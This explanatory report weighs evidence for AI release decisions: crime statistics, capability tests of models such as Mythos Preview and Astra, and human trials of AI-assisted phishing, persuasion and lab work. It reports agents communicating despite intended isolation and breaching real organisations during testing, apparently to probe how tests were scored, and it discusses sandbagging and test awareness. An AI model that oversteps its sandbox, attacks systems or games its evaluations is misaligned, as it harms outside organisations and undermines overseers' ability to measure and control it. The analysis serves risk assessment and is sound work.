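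### Harm from models before their release

In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published an independent investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had exchanged messages, although the company had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

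The argument that release decisions always rest on extrapolation starts from the premise that counted harm from AI comes from models people already use. These incidents contradict that premise, because Hugging Face suffered counted harm from models the public could not use. The premise should be narrowed to say that counted harm people do with AI comes from models they already have. The conclusion then covers fraud and a novice making a biological weapon, because both require a person to misuse the model. It does not cover harm that a model does on its own initiative, for which a developer can have direct evidence before release.

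The evidence is about the model's own conduct because no criminal chose the target or stood to profit. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scoring them. Such an intrusion provides no evidence about how many people would try to misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, or whether they could profit from its help. A model could also be very useful to a thief because of the same obedience that keeps it inside its test environment.

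The incidents do provide some evidence of the models' skill. A model that gets into a real company's systems has overcome defences that weren't built as an exercise. This should raise estimates of what it could do for a hacker who got past its safeguards, though it has no obvious bearing on romance fraud. The breach also affected OpenAI's plans before any outsider had misused the models. In August, the company announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

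Outsiders could also steal an unreleased model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that a group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through one of the company's vendors. If such a group committed crimes with the model, the developer would have a little direct evidence of misuse before general release. Anthropic's September report describes no such crime. Its only misuse case involving a model of that class concerns rivals who copied the model's abilities to train their own models.

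### Correction after release

A company that runs its model on its own computers can respond to misuse by banning accounts, tightening safeguards for all users, or withdrawing the model. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days while it worked out how large the operation was, and afterward it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users excessively. Governments can also force a withdrawal, and Anthropic has reported a US export-control directive to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

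These options support an argument for treating amplified and novel harms differently. Fraud consists of many small crimes, so a developer can release a model, observe the first cases, and correct its mistake before the total harm becomes large. A pandemic may not allow this, because the first case of misuse could cause the catastrophe. On this view, it matters less that the harm from fraud is hypothetical at release, since the developer will soon find out whether it occurs.

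How much this helps depends on how soon the developer finds out. If harm accumulates at a steady rate,

harm before correction = marginal effect per year × years until correction

The invented release from earlier adds $500 million of fraud a year. Victims lose about $83 million if the company notices and fixes the problem after two months, but $625 million if it waits for annual statistics and acts after 15 months. Both figures are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe, so the argument is right that society can usually survive a mistake about fraud. However, a ban doesn't return the victims' money.

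The small crimes are also less visible than the argument assumes. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to anyone who used the updated model, but the dating studio's customers did not know they were talking to a machine, and the studio's requests looked normal to Anthropic. The studio drew in at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic describes. The total effect is harder to see than the individual cases. Since 2022, the yearly growth rate of reported American losses has varied by 12 percentage points. At the 2025 level, that is about $2.5 billion, or six times what a multiplier of 1.02 would add. Nobody could find one model's effect in figures that vary this much for other reasons.

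A developer can therefore correct the misuse it detects but may never learn whether the release did more harm than it expected. Knowing that would matter more for the next release decision than knowing about the detected cases.

Bans also have limited effect. After Anthropic removed the platform that served virologists, its operator regained access within days and rerouted biology requests to more permissive models. Other offenders use login keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their requests look like those customers' own and are billed to them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models and still works.

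If criminals can switch to another company's model within days, a ban prevents little harm. By the same reasoning, releasing the first model added little harm, since the criminals would have used the other one. Five companies could each correctly find that releasing its own model adds almost no harm, even though criminals steal far more with the five models than they would with none. Correction by one company works best when the others act too, which is why Anthropic shared its findings about the dating apps with the developers of the other models involved.

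Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company cannot ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version, but criminals have no reason to install it. Release is therefore close to the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, even the ordinary kind that accumulates through small individual cases.

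### Limited release, from GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

A company can also try to learn from a small release before a large one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February it published only a small version, with about 124 million parameters (weights). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

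Outside researchers studied the model between these stages. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, and a separate group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The findings informed the next decision at each stage but never reversed the plan, and OpenAI released a larger version each time.

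The lack of misuse was weak evidence, because OpenAI had published the weights and could not see how people used them on their own computers. The evidence also came from smaller versions of GPT-2, so OpenAI still had to extrapolate when deciding about the full model. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an online service, partly because this made it easier to respond to misuse. That change helped later learning about misuse more than any single finding about GPT-2 did, because a company can investigate and ban users of an online service.

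Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These partners used it to find flaws in important software, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic also learned that partners and software maintainers could no longer check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them.

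In response to these results, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, which had been poorly represented in the first group. Many of the new members maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It did not open the model to everyone, because it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In September, Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5 were still unavailable to the general public.

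Glasswing produced good evidence about defence but very little about crime. Every partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a power company looking for flaws in its own software behaves differently from an extortion gang. The 10,000 flaws show what the model could offer attackers, but not how many attackers would use it or how often they would succeed against organisations that repair their software quickly.

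To get evidence about fraud, a company would have to give ordinary customers access to the new model. It could give access to a random 1% of them and compare how often its investigators ban their accounts and everyone else's. This would still be difficult, because offenders buy access in bulk. One network that Anthropic found had 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A random draw would admit about 54 of them, and the network could send all its most valuable requests through those. The company would learn that offenders want the new model, but the comparison would exaggerate how common they are.

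Limited release also changes the harm it is supposed to help predict. Criminals can't use flaws that Glasswing partners have already repaired, so a general release in a year should do less damage than one today. But Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If they do, cybercrime will rise even if Anthropic releases nothing, and evidence gathered in the spring of 2026 will be a poor guide to how much harm a release in 2027 would add.

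## Capability tests of a model before release

Crime statistics and case reports cover models that people already use. The main evidence about a new model comes from capability tests, in which the developer's staff or outside experts give the unreleased model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer, and record how far it gets. No one is harmed in these tests, so the company still has to estimate how much harm the tested skill would do once outsiders could use it.

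### How testers bring out a model's full ability

Cybersecurity tests take several forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Other tests check whether the model can find or use real flaws in an old version of a program, which programmers have since fixed. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps. Testers can also let a model search current software for flaws that nobody knows about.

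Released models refuse many harmful requests, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The company runs this version with the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, programs that give a model tools and let it work through many steps. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, it might also retrain the model for the task, as a criminal could.

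The biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed a similar method. Staff ran automated tests on snapshots from several points in the model's training and on a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Trials with human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier snapshot, after automated tests suggested its relevant skills were comparable to the final model's.

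OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. This makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss, although the Safety Advisory Group can still consider the test's reliability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches the Critical level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

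### The Mythos Preview decision

The FBI published its 2025 crime figures on 6 April 2026. The next day Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would give it only to organisations that would use it to secure important software. Anthropic says its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that it would not damage the company's own systems. The crimes in the FBI's figures therefore all happened before the model was in wide use even inside Anthropic.

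The decision rested on tests of the model's ability to attack software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

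Anthropic describes the formal version of this test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 exploits come from those trials, Mythos Preview succeeded about 72 per cent of the time. But almost every successful run used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors, and across both versions of the test it used four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attacker who has broken into one part of the program. So Mythos Preview could reliably write exploits, which Opus 4.6 could not, but it had not found 181 ways into a browser that people were using.

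In another test, the models made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the programs of about a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash in each case from tier 1, an ordinary crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs, all with the latest repairs installed.

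Old flaws may appear in a model's training data, so the team also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They put each program in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. Another copy of the model then checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

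Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details, and the public could verify much less. For some flaws it published cryptographic fingerprints, which will let readers confirm later that the company already had the findings in April.

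In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits was "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted rollout. They were most concerned that it could also combine partial footholds into a complete attack. They added that no public exploit test was hard enough for the model at the time of the decision, so Anthropic relied heavily on its own tests.

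Two harder tests by university researchers have since supported its judgement. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 of these cases, and no other model did so in any of them with the same set-up. On ExploitGym, it succeeded at 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic writes that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Under that policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The system card covers cybersecurity separately from the dangers Anthropic assesses under the policy, such as biological weapons and misaligned models. Anthropic therefore restricted the model based on its own judgement of the cyber results, without a threshold that required it to.

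Anthropic wrote in the announcement that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, and that the cost was hard to estimate. This baseline figure shows why a change in cybercrime would matter, but it contains no information about Mythos Preview. If the estimate had been half as large, the exploit results would have been the same and Anthropic would very probably have made the same decision.

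Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a large advance in developing exploits, well above the earlier trend, but a less clear advance in finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

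### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to take sensitive data from a protected database by stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate.

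Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). An attacker can also try again after a failure. If the true rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

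1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real company might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out, making later attempts much less likely to succeed. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, and cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

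### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

OpenAI had already made a similar judgement on weaker evidence. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the High-level safeguards as a precaution. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left out this uncertainty when he wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

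Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, found it strong on well-defined single tasks. But the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture". That description fits what OpenAI wrote better than Altman's post does. The label records how OpenAI decided to treat the model, not a measured ability.

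OpenAI was also uncertain about Astra at first. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

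Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI also restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to security.

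Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although none of its own thresholds required this, while OpenAI released Astra broadly just after placing it at the highest level in its framework. So even alarming test results don't determine whether a company releases a model. Each company also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for a general release. Anthropic thought in April that it still had to develop such safeguards, while OpenAI thought in September that it had them.

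### "Cannot rule out" in biology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers had already used the same reasoning in 2025 to justify extra safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in biology too, as it had other recent models.

Anthropic assessed both dangers in Mythos Preview, so its documents on the model allow a direct comparison. The lower biological threshold covers helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make known weapons. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed this threshold. The model could provide specific information that might save even experts a lot of time, so Anthropic applied classifiers that block dangerous requests and restricted who could be exempted from them. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could cause far more damage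 than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach it, because experts found that it overcomplicated experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

| Model and date | Danger | Conclusion from the tests | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out High | Released with High-level safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Large advance in developing exploits | Access for selected partners only |
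| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Known biological or chemical weapons | Hard to be confident either way | Classifiers and controls on exemptions |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out Critical | Slower release |
| Astra, 1–3 September 2026 | Cyberattacks | Meets Critical | Broad release, with limits on the strongest cyber tools |

In each case, the developer tested for an ability that would make serious harm more likely and chose its safeguards based on the results. Where the results were unclear, it acted as if the model might have the ability. None of these conclusions depended on a count of past crimes, which exists for cybercrime but not for biological attacks aided by an AI model. In its summary of the field, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes both dangers in almost the same words, noting that some developers' tests no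 longer rule out a "high" level of risk in cybersecurity and that several developers report the same for biology.

Tests can come closer to the harmful act in cybersecurity than in biology. A computer can safely check whether an exploit works. Responsible testers can't let a model help make and release a pathogen, so biological tests mostly stop at instructions, plans and designs. Anthropic notes that the real risk also depends on practical laboratory skill and the difficulty of acquiring materials, both of which are hard to quantify. More testing can therefore settle doubts about a model's cyber ability, as it did with Astra, while doubts about biological weapons are likely to last longer. The evidence differs in quality because of what testers can safely try, not because of the record of past cybercrime.

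In June, Anthropic dealt with both dangers by releasing one new model in two forms. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

### From a test score to a loss

A model that succeeds in a test has not harmed anyone. For its ability to carry out cyberattacks to cause harm, a real attacker would have to obtain that ability, start using it, attack more often or more effectively as a result, get past the victim's defences, and cause a loss.

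When developers test a model without safeguards, they assume that an attacker can already use its full capabilities. A real attacker would have to trick the safeguards, steal access, or wait for a rival model with fewer safeguards. Developers can test how well their safeguards resist such tricks, but they don't know how many criminals will try or how persistent they will be, and loss statistics don't help them estimate either. Case reports do show how offenders gained access to earlier models, for instance with stolen login keys, and the same methods may work again.

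Criminals who can get the model may have little use for it. Many intruders still rely on stolen passwords and fake emails, and don't need an unknown flaw. Cost could also put some of them off. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At Anthropic's partner price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a full attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A gang that extorts large companies could afford this, but someone who sends out fake parcel notices would have no reason to pay it.

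Lack of skill may hold criminals back less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Crime data and case reports can show which methods criminals use now, and so roughly how many would gain from a better supply of exploits, but not how many would change their methods.

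More exploits need not mean more attacks. Attackers have historically used only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. One explanation is that attackers already have more flaws than they need, so a model that finds thousands more would change little. Another is that most flaws took too much work to exploit, and Mythos Preview reduces that work. The historical percentage fits both explanations, but they lead to very different estimates of how much the model would multiply attacks.

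Whether an attack succeeds depends on the victim. Just Security describes delays of weeks to months between the publication of a fix and its installation, and many schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford good defences. But defenders can use the same models to find their flaws first. The FBI's complaint centre receives reports mainly from people whose defences failed. Without a count of failed attacks, nobody can use its figures to calculate the current success rate, let alone the rate with a new model.

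Past data are most useful for the final step, the loss from a successful attack. They show what victims of different crimes have typically lost, though the FBI's figures for ransomware leave out most of the damage. One capability test also produced a result in dollars. Cheng and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and it stole $35 million from them in a simulation. Real thieves had exploited all 12 contracts earlier in 2026, so the test shows that the model could have committed those thefts but not how much it would add to them.

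A simple formula shows how the steps combine:

multiplier = 1 + a × (n × s × l − 1)

Here a is the share of existing losses caused by criminals who obtain and adopt the model, and n, s and l are the factors by which those criminals' number of attacks, success rate and average loss per successful attack change. Suppose a is 10 per cent, these criminals attack twice as often, their success rate rises by a factor of 1.5, and the average loss stays the same. The multiplier is then 1 + 0.1 × (2 × 1.5 × 1 − 1) = 1.2. With a baseline of $500 billion a year, the release adds $100 billion a year.

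If only 2 per cent of the losses come from criminals who adopt the model, the multiplier falls to 1.04 and the added harm to $20 billion. If defenders also use the model, so that attacks succeed only half as often as before, that offsets the doubling in attacks and the release adds no harm. The baseline is a rough estimate, and the other numbers are invented. The same test score is compatible with all three results. The test provides some evidence about n and s, and crime statistics provide some about the baseline and l. Neither helps a developer much in estimating a, which matters as much as any other number in the formula.

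The formula also leaves out people who would take up hacking only because the model made it possible. They cause none of the existing losses, so a developer has to estimate their crimes directly, as it would for a novel harm.

### What the tests miss

Several objections to pre-release tests concern how test conditions differ from real ones. The targets are often easier than real ones, as the AI Security Institute acknowledges about its simulation. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. A critic could conclude that the alarming results apply only to undefended computers.

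Many real computers have weak protection, and not all the tests used easy targets. The ten programs that Mythos Preview took complete control of were fully patched, and the flaws in OpenBSD were in software that experts had examined for decades. The Institute is developing simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. Until it has results, estimates of what Mythos Preview could do to a well-run bank will remain much less certain than estimates of what it could do to a small firm with old software.

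Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model deliberately performs worse in tests, which is called sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

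Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy, but it can't produce a working exploit that the model doesn't know how to write, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Mythos Preview can attack software. It casts more doubt on Anthropic's conclusion that the same model falls short of the higher biological threshold, because that conclusion depends on the model having failed at something. Developers reach the same kind of conclusion whenever they decide that a model needs no special safeguards against a given danger.

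Users may also learn to get more out of a model than its testers did. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, since people keep inventing better scaffolds. Mythos Preview was still making progress in The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. In its first evaluation, the AI Security Institute reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a newer version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, so the Institute appears to have first tested a weaker model than the one those partners were already using.

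Testing against weakly defended targets makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while testing with limited budgets or early snapshots makes it look less dangerous. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out. Developers can reduce the second error by repeating their tests after release, when they know more about how people use the model, but by then they have already decided to release it.

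Existing tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic set it from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic no longer considers that test informative about its best models. Once a model gets full marks, the score can't show how much more it can do. Anthropic admits that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement, including its staff's impressions, as the models outgrow the tests that are easy to score.

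Sceptics of the Mythos Preview decision point to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and whose launch was not followed by a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The quiet launch is a reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, but it is weak evidence against a moderate increase in harm. If GPT-5.5 had raised losses from cybercrime by 5 per cent, nobody would have called it a catastrophe, and the FBI's annual total for 2026 will not appear until spring 2027.

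The cyber tests also have little bearing on the crimes that cost individual victims the most. Investment fraud depends on winning a stranger's trust, which a model can do well even if it is poor at exploits. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the framework no longer requires tests of this skill before release.

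## Experiments that measure what people do with AI help

Whether a model can win a stranger's trust depends on how the stranger reacts, which automated tests measure poorly, so researchers run experiments with people. They randomly assign participants to groups that differ only in the use of AI, then compare the groups' results. Without random assignment, the people who used AI might be more skilled or determined than those who didn't.

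In an uplift trial, participants carry out a task, some with a model and some without. In a phishing or persuasion trial, participants are the targets and receive messages written by either a model or a person. The measured effect is the difference between the groups. If 30 per cent of people click the link in an AI-written email and 20 per cent click the link in a human-written one, the effect is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

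### Phishing and romance scams

Phishing means tricking people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing uses personal details to make the trick more convincing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

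In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent of people clicked on the link. Among those who received emails written by human experts, 54 per cent clicked. The rate was also 54 per cent for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without human help, after GPT-4o had searched the web for information about each person. When a human could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56 per cent.

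The AI matched the experts in this sample, but the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group and the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The evidence on time and cost is stronger. Researching a target and writing a personal email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents. A gang that already employs good writers might therefore use AI to send many more emails without fooling a larger share of recipients.

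The largest recent successor is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 7,700 people. They were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The researchers started with only an email address, searched the web for its owner, and had a language model turn the results into a personal message. The security company Phishing Tackle reports that these messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

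With so many participants, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment compared personal emails with generic ones, and a person could write personal emails too. For mass phishing, this is still the right comparison, because few criminals would spend half an hour on each of 7,700 targets. The comparison is less useful for a decision about the next model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already write such emails in 2024, so criminals can get much of the threefold increase whatever a company releases next.

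Neither experiment included many older people, the group that loses the most money to fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 (11 per cent) clicked on a link. No volunteers received human-written emails for comparison, so the result shows that AI-written phishing emails can work on older people, but not whether they work better than human-written ones.

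*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the long conversations of investment and romance fraud. In this experiment, 22 people chatted for seven days with two partners they believed to be human. One was a human operator and the other was an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI more, and they did what it asked 46 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the human. The difference is large, but the sample is very small, and a different human operator might have done much better.

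### Raising real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. The 2,888 participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with the AI, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. Afterwards they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

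Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, comparing increases over the control group rather than total donations. If the control group had given 40 pence each (an invented figure), the canvassers would have collected 46.6 pence per person and the AI 61.3 pence, only about a third more. Using three as the multiplier for fraud would therefore exaggerate the effect of AI, even if swindlers worked exactly like canvassers.

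The effect had also faded about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect a difference between the groups. This matters much less for fraud than for a political campaign, because a thief only has to convince the victim until the money has left the account, while a campaign needs people to remember its arguments on election day.

Three companion experiments on political opinions suggest where the AI's advantage comes from. AI persuaded people better than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A scammer could therefore benefit from using AI in long chats, though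 probably not in a single short email. The advantage over real scam workers may be smaller than the advantage over canvassers, since scam workers can use scripts and the experiment stopped canvassers from pasting in prepared text.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial for the standard example of a novel harm, a novice who makes a biological weapon. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

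One group of 76 people could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff who judged the participants' samples did not know which group had produced them.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), and so did five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This doesn't show whether the models helped, because one more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have put the group with models ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more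 than doubling it, or anything in between.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because the tasks turned out to be much harder, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because so few participants had finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. The analysis deserves less weight because they had not planned it in advance. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with AI making untrained people five or ten times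 as successful.

The participants' progress suggests the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials.

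The measured benefit of AI was much larger in a trial of written work. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is just above the high end of the laboratory estimate. The two trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a company could overestimate the help a novice gets in a laboratory if it tested only written answers.

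*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against seeking statistical significance in such trials at all. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's work, on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step results from the Massachusetts laboratory support this recommendation, since they are more informative than the count of four against five. However, a company about to release a model does have to decide whether to go ahead, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of how large the effect is.

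### Trials of both harms, months after the models

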